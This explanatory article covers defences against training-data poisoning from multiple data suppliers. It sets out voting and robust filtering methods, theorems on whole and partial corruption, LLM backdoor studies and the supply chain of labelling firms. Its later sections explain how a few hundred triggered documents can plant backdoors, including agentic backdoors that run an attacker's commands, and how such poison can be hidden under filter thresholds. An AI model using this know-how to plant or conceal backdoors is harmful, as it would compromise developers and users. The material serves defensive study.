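The learner can also keep every source and limit each one's influence. It trains a separate model on each source's data, and the models vote on each answer. A corrupt source controls one vote, no matter how much data it supplies or what the data contain.

Suppose 15 of 20 models classify an email as "spam" and five as "legitimate". Changing one supplier's data can change at most one vote, which cuts the margin of ten by two. Four corrupt suppliers could therefore narrow the result to 11 to 9 at most, and "spam" would still win. In general, if the margin is M, fewer than M/2 corrupt suppliers cannot change the result. This holds for each input separately, even if the poison is too rare to change any supplier's average.

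Dividing training data helps because an attacker then needs more poisoned samples to succeed, according to a textbook published by eCampusOntario. But the limit of one vote per supplier applies only if each supplier's data stay together. If a buyer mixed all the deliveries and split them at random into 20 parts, one hostile supplier's 10,000 samples would be spread across the training data of all 20 models.

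The margin guarantees that a few suppliers can't change the answer, but the answer may still be wrong because each model learns from only one supplier's data. Konstantinov and Lampert tested a method that takes the median of the models' predicted probabilities, which amounts to a majority vote except in ties. With all 957 products and no deliberate corruption, its error was 32.5 percent, compared with 31.2 percent for pooling.

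Majority voting also gradually becomes less accurate as the number of corrupt sources approaches half. If 25 of 51 sources are corrupt and their models all vote for the same wrong answer, the result is correct only if all 26 honest models vote for the right one. In tests by Iofinova and colleagues, accuracy under majority voting fell from 74.3 percent with ten corrupt states to 65.8 percent with 25.

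### When one score per source is not enough

Many methods give each source a score, discard the sources with the worst scores and average the rest. *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity* (Tian, Li and Avella Medina, 2026) proves that this can be far from optimal for estimating a mean with many entries. With d entries and Gaussian data, an adversary can cause an error of order ε√(d/n), whatever score is used. The lower limit on any method's error is of order ε/√n, apart from sampling error and differences between honest sources. The theorem assumes that d is at least as large as the number of sources.

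Suppose each source supplies n = 100 samples with d = 1,000 entries, each entry has a variance of 1, and a fraction ε = 0.05 of the sources are corrupt. An honest source's mean is off by about 0.1 in a typical entry, but across all 1,000 entries these errors put it about √(d/n) = 3.16 from the truth. If the corrupt sources all place their means 3.16 from the truth in the same direction, they can't be distinguished from honest sources by distance. They still move the average by 0.05 × 3.16 = 0.158, because their errors add up while the honest sources' errors mostly cancel.

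Regularizers that pull each source's estimate towards a common centre have the same weakness. In a simple version, every source pulls on the centre with equal force. Moving the centre a distance t from the truth changes the honest sources' average pull by only about t/√(d/n), so the centre has to move about ε√(d/n) before the honest pull balances the corrupt one.

In the direction of the attack, the corrupt means are more than 30 standard deviations from the truth. The filter that Tian and colleagues propose finds this direction by comparing variances, much as Jain and Orlitsky's filter does for sets of values:

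1. Use the spread of samples within each source to predict how much honest means should vary. Ignore sources whose spread resembles that of too few others.
2. Find the direction in which the variance of the source means most exceeds this prediction.
3. If the excess is below a set limit, stop and average the remaining sources.
4. Otherwise, take the fraction ε of sources farthest from the average in that direction. Delete one of them at random, with probability proportional to its squared distance, and return to step 2.

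In the example, the corrupt sources add about 0.475 to a variance that should be 0.01. With 1,000 sources, chance alone would raise the largest variance in any direction to only about 0.04, so the attack is easy to detect.

| d = 1,000, n = 100, ε = 0.05 | Size of error, without constants or logarithms |
|---|---|
| One honest source alone | 3.16 |
| Damage possible with one score per source | 0.158 |
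| Sampling error with 1,000 sources | 0.100 |
| Corruption term in the filter's guarantee | 0.030 |
| Lower limit on corruption error | 0.005 |

The filter's guarantee is above the lower limit here because estimating the honest covariance from short batches adds an error of about 0.025. This term becomes unimportant once n is at least about d. Constants also matter, and the proven minimum damage for score-based methods is 0.0088 with its constant included.

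For a buyer with few suppliers, the extra factor of √d hardly matters. Ordinary sampling error is √(d/(nN)), and the term with the extra factor, ε√(d/n), exceeds it only if more than √N sources are corrupt. With 20 suppliers, that means at least five. The new filter therefore mainly helps learners with hundreds or thousands of sources.

Tian and colleagues train models by applying the filter to the sources' gradients at each step. They tested this on phone sensor data from 30 volunteers, training models to distinguish sitting from other activities. They flipped the labels and distorted the measurements for a random quarter of the volunteers. The honest volunteers' personal models had an average error of 2.3 percent, compared with 5.9 percent when volunteers trained alone and 14.9 percent with pooling. However, the attack was crude, and the theorem requires losses that are strongly convex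 near the solution, which rules out most neural networks.

### What does it cost to remove an honest supplier?

All of these methods look for sources that are different or that make the model worse, but neither trait proves bad intent. *Robust and Adaptive Spectral Method for Representation Multi-Task Learning with Contamination* (Huang, Feng and Ying, 2025) uses "outlier", "contaminated" and "adversarially attacked" interchangeably for sources that don't share the common structure. This makes sense for the mathematics, but a buyer would want to keep a source that is honest but unusual and drop one that is deliberately corrupting the data.

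Sometimes the data can't settle whether a supplier is bad or just different, as with the two firms that reported a mean score of 5.2 when 18 others reported 5.0. Tian and colleagues prove that this ambiguity makes some error unavoidable in the worst case. That error is of order √ε times the typical distance (the root mean square) between a source's own mean and the overall average, where ε is the fraction of bad sources.

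FLEA's default settings always discard nearly half of the sources. If two of 20 suppliers are hostile, it also discards at least seven honest ones. This does little harm when suppliers are interchangeable, since having 11 honest suppliers instead of 18 raises sampling error by about 28 percent. But FLEA also treats data from a different mix of people as suspicious, so it may reject a supplier that mainly serves a minority group.

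The methods treat specialist suppliers differently. The only supplier of legal contracts in the gradient example has a high discrepancy with a reference set that contains no contracts, and it resembles none of the other suppliers. In a vote, 19 models trained without contracts can outvote the one trained on them. Retraining without the supplier is a fairer test if the evaluation data include trusted contracts, because the model should then get worse without the supplier's data.

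Whether to remove a suspicious supplier also depends on how easily the buyer could replace it. Suppose the model makes errors on 10 percent of contracts if the specialist is honest, 60 percent if it is hostile, and 40 percent without its data. Removing an honest specialist would raise the error rate by 30 percentage points, while removing a hostile one would lower it by 20. The buyer should therefore remove the specialist only if the chance that it is hostile is above 60 percent. If 17 other suppliers delivered similar contracts, removing one would barely affect the error rate, so a much weaker suspicion would be enough to justify removal.

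## What if a supplier is only partly compromised?

If only a few suppliers have bad data, the theorems about whole-source corruption still apply, and the main loss is the good data that the buyer discards along with the bad. If most suppliers have a little bad data each, those theorems no longer apply, and larger deliveries don't help.

An adversary who can replace a whole batch can also replace just 5 percent of it, so a supplier with one dishonest employee can count as a corrupt source. Suppose two of a buyer's 20 suppliers each fake 500 of their 10,000 samples. Any guarantee that holds for two wholly hostile suppliers also holds here, and the buyer doesn't have to work out which samples are fake. If a filter drops both suppliers, it removes 1,000 fake samples and 19,000 good ones, which raises the sampling error by about 5 percent. This is a small loss if the other 18 suppliers deliver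 the same kind of data.

Now suppose the same 1,000 fake samples come from all 20 suppliers, 50 from each. Then ε is 1 and the buyer has no honest majority. Even Tian and colleagues' filter, which allows for real differences between honest sources, assumes that the adversary leaves every honest source's data unchanged.

### Concentrated and spread-out poison

Bad samples can do far more harm when they are spread across suppliers. Suppose a buyer estimates an average from 100 suppliers with 10,000 samples each. The honest data have a variance of at most 1, and 1 percent of all the samples are bad. The table shows how large an error the adversary can cause, ignoring constants.

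| Suppliers with bad samples | Bad share of each one's data | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.001 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.003 |
| 25 | 4% | 0.005 |
| 50 | 2% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.1 |

The first three errors are √(ε/n), the rate for whole-source corruption. In the last two rows, the buyer's best option is to pool the samples and use a robust estimator for individual bad samples, which has an error of √0.01. The error changes more gradually than the table shows, because the constants grow as the share of affected suppliers approaches half.

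An adversary who can alter deliveries from 50 of 100 suppliers can make two worlds with different means look the same. In world A, one honest sample in 100 is 10 and the rest are 0, so the mean is 0.1. The adversary changes every 10 to a 0 in half of the deliveries. In world B, every honest sample is 0, so the mean is 0, and the adversary adds about 100 tens to each of 50 deliveries. In both worlds, half of the suppliers report some tens and half report none.

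Data with lighter tails are easier to protect, but spreading the bad samples across suppliers, rather than concentrating them in one, still multiplies the error by √n = 100, as it did for heavy-tailed data. For pooled Gaussian samples, the error is of the order of the corruption rate, so it is about 0.01 when 1 percent of each supplier's samples are bad. If one supplier holds all the bad samples, the error is ε/√n, or about 0.0001.

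### Corruption at both levels

Aliakbarpour and colleagues study a model with both kinds of corruption. A fraction ε of the sources is wholly corrupt, and in every other source the adversary may replace a fraction α of the samples after reading all the data. The honest samples share one mean, and their variance is at most 1 in every direction.

If ε + 5α is below 1/18, the polynomial-time algorithm has an error of O(√α), and no method can achieve a smaller order. The batch size n doesn't appear in this error, and neither does the number of wholly corrupt sources, because a partly corrupt source has at least one bad sample. α is therefore at least 1/n, which makes √α larger than √(ε/n).

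More data can't reduce the error because the adversary can bias every supplier in the same way. Suppose seven in 1,000 honest samples equal 10 and the rest equal 0, so the mean is 0.07. A delivery of 10,000 samples contains about 70 tens. An adversary with α = 0.01 can change up to 100 samples in each delivery, so it changes all the tens to zeros. The buyer then receives only zeros, just as it would if the true mean were 0, and comparing suppliers doesn't help because they all deliver the same data. Larger deliveries don't help either because, as with pooled data, the adversary can change proportionally more samples.

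The algorithm still gains something from knowing the sources, because it removes nearly all the damage from the wholly corrupt ones. With ε = 0.05 and α = 0.001, pooling the samples and treating 5.1 percent of them as bad would give an error of √0.051, or about 0.23. The algorithm's error is about 0.03. It has to clean the samples and the sources together:

1. It looks for at least (1 − ε)N sources and at least (1 − α)n samples from each of them, such that the chosen samples have a variance of at most 2 in every direction.
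2. It also requires the averages of these cleaned batches to have a variance of at most about 1/n + α/ε in every direction.

The algorithm again uses a sum-of-squares relaxation to make the search fast. The limit in step 2 explains the error. As in the mean-shift theorem, a fraction ε of sources can move an average by about √ε times the standard deviation of the source means. Here that shift is √(ε/n + α), which is of order √α.

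The theorem covers only low rates of corruption. Even with no hostile suppliers, α must be below 1/90, or about 1.1 percent. With one hostile supplier in 20, it must be below about 0.11 percent, and with two in 20, the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem also requires about (d/α) log(d/δ) samples in total, where δ is the probability of failure. For d = 1,000, α = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, that is about 10 million samples, ignoring the constant factor.

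Partial compromise adds less error when the distributions are discrete. If an employee replaces each sample with probability α, regardless of what the sample contains, the supplier's distribution moves by at most α in total variation distance. Qiao and Valiant's model already includes this kind of change in η, the difference between honest sources. The error then has a term of order α instead of √α, but larger batches don't reduce that term either.

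### Attacks that keep most of the data honest

An adversary with only partial control of a few parties can still do some damage, whatever the learner does. *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2018) calls this kind of attack (k, p)-poisoning. The adversary picks k parties, and whenever one of them submits a sample, the adversary may draw it from a different distribution within total variation distance p of the honest one. In the notation used here, k is εN and p is α. Setting α to 1 gives whole-source corruption, and setting ε to 1 gives every party a little bad data.

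Let P be the probability that training ends badly when nobody cheats. The bad outcome could be an error rate above 5 percent, or a wrong label for one particular email. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that some choice of k parties lets the adversary raise this probability to at least about

P^(1 − εα)

The attack works by selecting among honest samples:

1. When the adversary controls the next sample, it draws a candidate from the party's honest distribution.
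2. It simulates the rest of the data collection and the training.
3. If the simulated training ends badly, it submits the candidate. Otherwise it returns to step 1.

The honest party could have supplied any one of the submitted samples. If honest labels are always correct, the adversary's labels are correct too, so a buyer who checked the samples one by one would find nothing false.

The guaranteed increase is small when most of the data stay honest. Suppose that P is 0.05 and two of 20 suppliers are corrupt. If the adversary controls a tenth of their data, the probability rises to 0.0515, and if it controls all of it, to 0.067. Rare failures increase by a larger factor. With full control of the same two suppliers, a failure with a probability of one in 10,000 becomes 2.5 times as likely, though it is still rare. (The 2018 text also gives a simpler bound, in which the probability of success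 always falls by a factor of at least 1 − εα. That can't hold in general, because a learner that ignores its data succeeds just as often under attack.)

This bound depends only on the product εα, the overall share of the data that the adversary controls. It is the same whether one supplier in 100 is wholly corrupt or all 100 have 1 percent bad data. This is consistent with the table above because the theorem gives only the minimum damage for every learner, and spread-out poison can do much more.

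The attack would also take a great deal of computation against a large model. It runs in polynomial time, but each pass through its steps requires a simulated training run. The adversary must also be able to draw samples like those of the other parties.

### Fully and partly poisoned datasets

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, compare the two kinds of corruption for models trained by gradient descent. A fraction ε of the parties have datasets that the adversary can rewrite completely, and in every other dataset it can rewrite a fraction α of the samples. The error is the amount by which the trained model's loss on the honest training data exceeds the lowest possible loss. They prove that the best achievable error is of order

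(εζ² + ασ²)/c

Here ζ measures how far one honest party's average gradient is from the average across all honest parties, σ measures how far a single sample's gradient is from its own party's average, and c measures how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. The theorem covers convex losses with enough curvature and some non-convex ones.

Rewriting whole datasets is therefore worse than rewriting the same share of every dataset only if ζ exceeds σ. The table compares the two attacks, ignoring constants, for σ = 1 and c = 1, with 5 percent of the data bad.

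| Difference between parties (ζ) | 5 percent of parties wholly poisoned | 5 percent of every dataset poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000005 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that wholly poisoned datasets are the more serious threat in practice, because real parties' data often differ a lot. That reasoning requires the parties' averages to differ by more than single samples from the same party do. Suppliers following the same instructions would rarely differ that much, but a supplier of legal contracts and a supplier of computer code might.

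If all the parties draw from the same distribution, their average gradients differ only by chance, and ζ² is about σ²/n. The two error terms are then proportional to ε/n and α. When the task is to estimate an average, this error is a squared distance, so taking square roots gives the rates √(ε/n) and √α, which produce the 0.001 and 0.1 in the example with 100 suppliers.

The argument that the α term is unavoidable uses a single dataset. Suppose that 95 of its 100 values are 0, the other five are large, and the adversary has written five values. The honest mean is 0 if the adversary wrote the large values, but higher if it wrote five of the zeros. Giving every party a copy of this dataset adds no information, so having more parties doesn't help determine which values the adversary wrote.

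To reach the best order of error, each honest party first computes a trimmed mean of its own samples' gradients, and the server then takes a trimmed mean across parties. A buyer who holds all the deliveries could do both steps itself. These results cover only attacks meant to raise the overall loss, and the paper leaves attacks on particular inputs to future work.

### Is whole-source corruption a cautious assumption?

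Whole-source corruption is a cautious assumption because it allows for any number of fake samples in a bad supplier's delivery. The buyer doesn't have to guess whether a dishonest employee wrote 5 percent of it or half.

Defending against an even stronger adversary may also add little training error. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that a method designed for Byzantine machines achieves the best possible order of training error against parties that can only poison their data. They conclude that Byzantine defences are not overkill against data poisoning.

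The assumption is much less cautious about how many suppliers have bad data. A buyer who plans for two hostile suppliers in 20 also assumes that the other 18 deliveries contain no adversarial samples. In the example with 100 suppliers, one bad sample in each delivery makes α equal to 0.0001. Aliakbarpour and colleagues' rates then give a worst-case error of √α, or 0.01, ignoring constants. That is ten times the worst-case error from 10,000 bad samples sent by one supplier. The worst case involves heavy-tailed data. For Gaussian data, both errors would be about 0.0001.

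Defences built for wholly corrupt sources can also be the wrong choice against an attacker with limited power. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks (2024)* studies attackers who can change only the labels of their data. If the parties' data differ enough, the error from plainly averaging their gradients is within a constant factor of the best possible, and robust methods can't always beat it. A false label often changes a gradient by only a limited amount, while a robust method may discard honest parties whose data are unusual.

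The Byzantine model can exaggerate a vendor's power in another way. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, study uniform stability, which is the most that changing one honest training sample can change the model's loss on any input. It limits the generalization error, which Ye and colleagues also studied. For convex losses and a robust method that averages the most consistent group of gradients, the two kinds of corruption worsen stability by different amounts:

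- Poisoned datasets add a term proportional to ε/(1 − ε).
- Byzantine machines can add at least a constant times √(ε/(1 − 2ε)), if they make up at least a third of the total.

At ε = 0.4, these expressions are 0.67 and 1.4. In the proof, the Byzantine machines read the honest gradients and change their behaviour as soon as one honest sample changes. A data vendor can't do this, because it has to commit to its data before training starts. Boudou and colleagues have no strong lower bound when fewer than a third of the machines are Byzantine, so the theory doesn't establish the same gap for two hostile suppliers in 20. This comparison also uses only datasets that are either clean or entirely poisoned, so the result doesn't cover partial compromise.

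A buyer should therefore plan for some wholly corrupt suppliers and, separately, for a low rate of bad samples in every supplier's data. The second precaution matters most when suppliers share subcontractors or software.

### Does splitting a vendor help?

A buyer can treat each vendor's teams, delivery dates or worker accounts as separate sources. This restores the honest majority if the bad samples are concentrated in a minority of these groups. The table uses the earlier example of 100 suppliers, each with 100 bad samples out of 10,000. Ignoring constants, it applies the rate for whole-source corruption where most groups are clean and the rate for spread-out poison elsewhere.

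| Where each supplier's bad samples are | Groups per supplier | Groups with bad samples | Samples per group | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, with no split | 1 | 100% | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| In one team | 10 | 10% | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| On one day | 100 | 1% | 100 | 0.01 |
| In four accounts | 10 | 40% | 1,000 | 0.02 |
| One on every day | 100 | 100% | 100 | 0.1 |

Splitting each firm's data by team reduces the error by a factor of ten if one team in each firm is responsible for the bad samples. Splitting more finely, by day, gives no further improvement, because the smaller share of corrupt groups only offsets the smaller batches. Splitting doesn't help if the bad samples are spread over every group. A random split would usually spread them this way, so the groups need to reflect how a compromise is likely to happen.

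Splitting also increases the error when a whole supplier is corrupt. If one supplier in 100 is hostile and the rest are clean, treating each supplier's data as one batch gives an error of about 0.001. Splitting each supplier's data into 100 daily batches leaves ε at 0.01 but cuts n to 100, which raises the error to 0.01.

A buyer could reduce this error by taking a robust average over the teams inside each vendor, then another over the vendors. By the same rates, one corrupt team in ten would shift each vendor's figure by up to about 0.01, and one wholly corrupt vendor in 100 would add little more than 0.001 to the error.

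The buyer, not the vendor, should decide how many groups each vendor has. Suppose the groups are teams, and 18 honest vendors report five each while two hostile vendors report 50 each. Hostile teams then outnumber honest ones by 100 to 90, although nine in ten vendors are honest. The buyer can prevent this by giving every vendor the same number of groups, or by grouping data by delivery dates that the buyer recorded itself.

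Groups inside one firm are also less independent than separate firms. They may share managers, instructions and software, so one compromise could affect them all. Honest groups may also differ from each other. Data from a team that handles difficult cases, or from a month when the instructions changed, can look suspicious without being compromised. Smaller batches make such differences harder to distinguish from chance.

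Splitting can help even without a clean majority, if the buyer knows which groups are more reliable. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* gives the example of biomedical datasets, where the rate of bad data may vary by institution and by date. For values between −1 and 1, the best squared error is of order 1/m + t², where m is the number of samples with a corruption rate of at most t, and the buyer chooses t to minimize the sum. The buyer needs to know the rates only to within a constant factor and can often estimate them from past performance.

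Suppose a vendor has one audited team with 10,000 samples, 0.1 percent of them bad, and other teams with a million samples in total, 5 percent of them bad. Using only the audited team's data gives an error of about 0.01, while using all the data gives an error of about 0.05. The buyer would do better to ignore the other teams' data, even though it makes up 99 percent of the samples.

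## Does a small average error rule out a backdoor?

A small average error does not rule out a backdoor. The theorems limit the error averaged over everything honest people write, while a backdoor affects only inputs that contain the attacker's trigger. If one honest email in a million contains the trigger, misclassifying every such email raises a spam filter's risk by at most 0.000001. If honest people never write the trigger, a filter with the backdoor can still have zero excess risk.

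A small total variation distance does not rule out the attack, for the same reason. A limit on the distance between means is an even weaker guarantee, because a dataset can have the correct average rating and still include a few hundred documents that teach a model to respond to a trigger.

### An attack smaller than the bound

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose 20 suppliers deliver a million documents each and one supplier is hostile. Then ε = 0.05, n = 1,000,000 and ε/√n = 0.00005. The hostile supplier imitates the honest ones in all but 250 documents, which pair a trigger with the behaviour it wants to plant.

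Those 250 documents make up 0.0000125 of the 20 million, which is a quarter of ε/√n. Ignoring sampling error, an estimate that includes all 250 is within 0.0000125 of the honest distribution in total variation distance, so it satisfies the bound even though it contains the whole attack.

A better algorithm wouldn't change this. Qiao and Valiant's lower bound means that no method can guarantee this buyer an error below 0.000018 in total variation distance, which is more than the attack's share of the data. The proven guarantees are much looser, with a bound of about 0.006 for Jain and Orlitsky's filter, or 480 times the attack's share.

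### How many documents does a backdoor need?

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models got more data, at about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

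Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers gave each model 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output, which measures how unpredictable the text is. They counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a success. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100.

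The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where raising the total number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

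Adding 20 honest suppliers would halve the adversary's term in the theorems. But the 250 poisoned documents would remain, and these experiments suggest that 20 million more honest documents would do little to weaken their effect.

Extra clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German 72 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never when it didn't.

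The poisoned lists alone don't seem to show whether German goes with the name or with the task of listing numbers. The clean lists resolve the ambiguity because they contain the task without the name. A buyer who tests each supplier's data by training a separate model on it could therefore find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by training on the combined data.

### Is 250 a general threshold?

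Other behaviours have needed more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tried to make a 4-billion-parameter model add a hidden malicious action to its normal work. They fine-tuned it 161 times, varying the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share, but the threshold was several times higher.

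Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned only the initial training data, then applied clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. With 0.1 percent of the data poisoned and an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the largest model issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of test prompts. The table gives their results for a rarer trigger, which worked less well.

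| Study | Stage poisoned | Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Initial training | Gibberish | 100 | Failed at every size |
| Souly and colleagues | Initial training | Gibberish | 250 | Worked at every size |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Answers in German | 50 to 90 | Success rate passed 80% |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Hidden malicious action | Below 750 | Never reached 90% success |
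| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Hidden malicious action | From about 1,000 | Often reached 90% success |
| Hu and colleagues | Initial training | Attacker's command | 2,500 | 1.4% of prompts, one run |
| Hu and colleagues | Initial training | Attacker's command | About 500,000 | 10.5% of prompts |

The evidence therefore supports a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples for a given behaviour and training method, but not one number for all behaviours and methods. In one test by Souly and colleagues, changing the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, changed the number needed from 20 to 90. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so they didn't test whether the number stays fixed as the data grow. They found that larger models were easier to attack, at least up to 4 billion parameters. In its own account of the 2025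 study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

Later training may also remove a backdoor. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German, then almost eliminated it by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 German questions with English answers. But that training targeted the planted behaviour directly, which a developer can't do without knowing what the behaviour is. Results for general preference training are mixed. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), it switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. The file-path backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted fell only from 92.0 to 91.3 percent.

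### Why ordinary tests miss it

Developers usually judge a model by its average performance on clean data, and a backdoor barely changes that average. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models in the command experiment averaged 58.5 percent on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean model.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, explain why a small average error doesn't rule out a backdoor, using a model simple enough to solve exactly, a single artificial neuron that separates two bell-shaped clouds of data. The attacker shifts a fraction π of the points in one cloud in a chosen direction and relabels them. For a trigger of fixed strength, the attack's success rate grows in proportion to π, while clean accuracy changes only in proportion to π², which is one in a million when π is 0.001.

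They also find that a neuron which learns its own features is easier to attack. With 100 times fewer poisoned samples, an attacker needs a trigger ten times stronger against a linear classifier, but only about 3.2 times stronger against a neuron that has learned to detect the trigger. This theory covers a single neuron, so it may explain the results with language models but doesn't predict their thresholds.

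Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, study only average performance. They prove that if the training objective varies smoothly with the poison rate, the loss on clean data generally rises with the square of that rate. In their own language models, the loss followed a different power. They didn't test for backdoors, so we can't tell from their results whether a model with a tiny rise in loss contains one.

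### When would a filter remove the supplier?

A filter that drops the hostile supplier also drops its backdoor. But the filter can only do this if the poison makes the supplier's data look unusual, and 250 poisoned documents in a million can change the share of documents with any given property by at most 0.00025.

The table shows how many poisoned documents a delivery can contain for ε = 0.05 while staying within 3√(ln(6e/ε)/n) of the median, the distance Jain and Orlitsky's proof allows. The counts hold if the trigger never appears in honest data and the supplier's delivery is otherwise typical.

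| Documents per supplier (n) | ε/√n | Poisoned documents that fit under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0016 | 230 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005 | 720 |
| 100,000 | 0.00016 | 2,300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00005 | 7,200 |

Larger deliveries reduce the average error, but the number of poisoned documents that can be hidden in each one grows in proportion to √n. A backdoor that needs a fixed number of documents is therefore easier to hide in a larger delivery. A buyer could set tighter limits than the proof does, but when n is a million, the number of an honest supplier's documents that fall in a set with probability one half still has a standard deviation of 500, twice the number used in the attack.

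The discrepancy filter for classifiers has the same problem. The 250 documents change any model's average loss on the delivery by at most 0.00025, while the filter's threshold would be about 0.008.

In a few cases, the filter would remove a delivery that contains rare poison. The 250 poisoned documents would stand out if the delivery held only 1,000. A hostile supplier might also fill the rest of its delivery with low-quality or mislabelled text, and the filter could remove the delivery for that. Or the buyer might happen to test for the trigger, which appears 250 times in one delivery and never in the other 19 million documents. To do this without knowing the trigger, the buyer would have to check every phrase that only one supplier uses, and honest suppliers have many of those, such as product names and standard footers.

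If some parameters mattered only for the trigger, taking the median of the suppliers' gradients could also block the attack, just as it filters out the contribution of the only supplier of legal contracts. In a real network, most parameters serve many purposes, so a small malicious change to a gradient could be hard to distinguish from the differences between honest suppliers.

The buyer may not have to catch every hostile supplier. If five suppliers deliver 50 poisoned documents each and the filter removes three of those suppliers, 100 poisoned documents remain, which was too few to implant a backdoor in the gibberish experiments. But poison can also come from honest suppliers. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that attackers can get text into web-crawled training data by posting it on public discussion pages.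 Several honest suppliers could collect the same posts, so removing one supplier would leave the other copies in place.

### What would a strong enough guarantee cost?

A buyer could ask for a small error within each important group of inputs. Suppose each supplier provides a million documents, and one in 10,000 is a contract. An overall error of 0.00005 in total variation distance allows an error of up to 0.5 among contracts. Each supplier has about 100 contracts, so if the buyer compares the suppliers on contracts alone, the error term becomes ε/√100, or 0.005. Sampling error from the 2,000 contracts adds about 0.01.

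This requires an honest majority among the suppliers of contracts and enough contracts from each. For a group that makes up one document in a million, each supplier would have about one example. The buyer must also list the groups in advance. This kind of guarantee can't cover a phrase the attacker invented, because the honest suppliers have no examples of it to compare.

A guarantee that applies to each input separately would cover backdoors triggered by invented phrases. A vote among models trained on separate suppliers' data gives such a guarantee when the margin is wide enough, but the buyer has to train and run 20 models, each on a twentieth of the data.

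Person-level privacy, applied to suppliers, would limit how much hostile suppliers can raise the probability that training produces a backdoor. With ρ = 1, replacing one honest supplier with a hostile one multiplies that probability by at most e, or about 2.7, and replacing two multiplies it by at most about 7.4. If a backdoor had a one-in-a-million chance of arising with honest suppliers, two hostile ones could raise it to at most about 7.4 in a million. An adversary with partial control can always make a bad outcome somewhat more likely.

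The method of Kamath and colleagues needs far more than 20 suppliers even for a distribution over 1,000 words, and it doesn't apply to language models. Any method with this guarantee would also learn very little from a supplier whose data no other supplier could provide.

Hu and colleagues expect some poison to get past any data filter, because the filter would have to catch nearly all of it. They think it is more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, which doesn't require knowing the trigger.

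## Does the model fit a compromised labelling firm?

The model fits a labelling firm best when the developer chooses the items, assigns them at random and gives some of them to several workers. It fits worse when workers write their own prompts, or when labelling firms share workers or software. In 2026, a breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, began with software that thousands of other companies also used.

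### How labels reach a developer

Mercor recruits specialists such as engineers, lawyers and doctors, and pairs them with AI laboratories that need human judgement. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Dina (2026) in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. A specialist might write questions, score a chatbot's answers or choose the better of two answers.

Developers use choices between answers, called preference data, to train a reward model that predicts which answer a person would choose. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

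A label may pass through several hands before it reaches the developer, and any of them could be the "source" in the theorems.

| Possible source | What one compromise can change | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | Everything the firm delivers | A developer may use only two or three firms for a task |
| Subcontractor | One team's work, possibly for several firms | The firm may not disclose who did the work |
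| Worker | One person's labels | The same person may work for several firms |
| Account | Labels submitted under one login | One person may run many accounts |
| Quality checker | Every label the checker approves or rejects | The checker's influence cuts across many workers' batches |

Records of who produced a label are most reliable at the level of the firm or account. Mercor (2026) notes that many of its customers use their own platforms instead of Mercor's. Those customers can log which account submitted each label, but they may still depend on the firm to tell them who was using the account.

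The theorems require most of the firms that label the same kind of item to be honest, but developers rarely publish how many such firms they use. When OpenAI stopped using the labelling firm Scale AI in 2025, a spokesperson said that Scale had met only a small fraction of OpenAI's data needs, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). We can't infer from this how many other firms did similar work.

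### The Mercor breach

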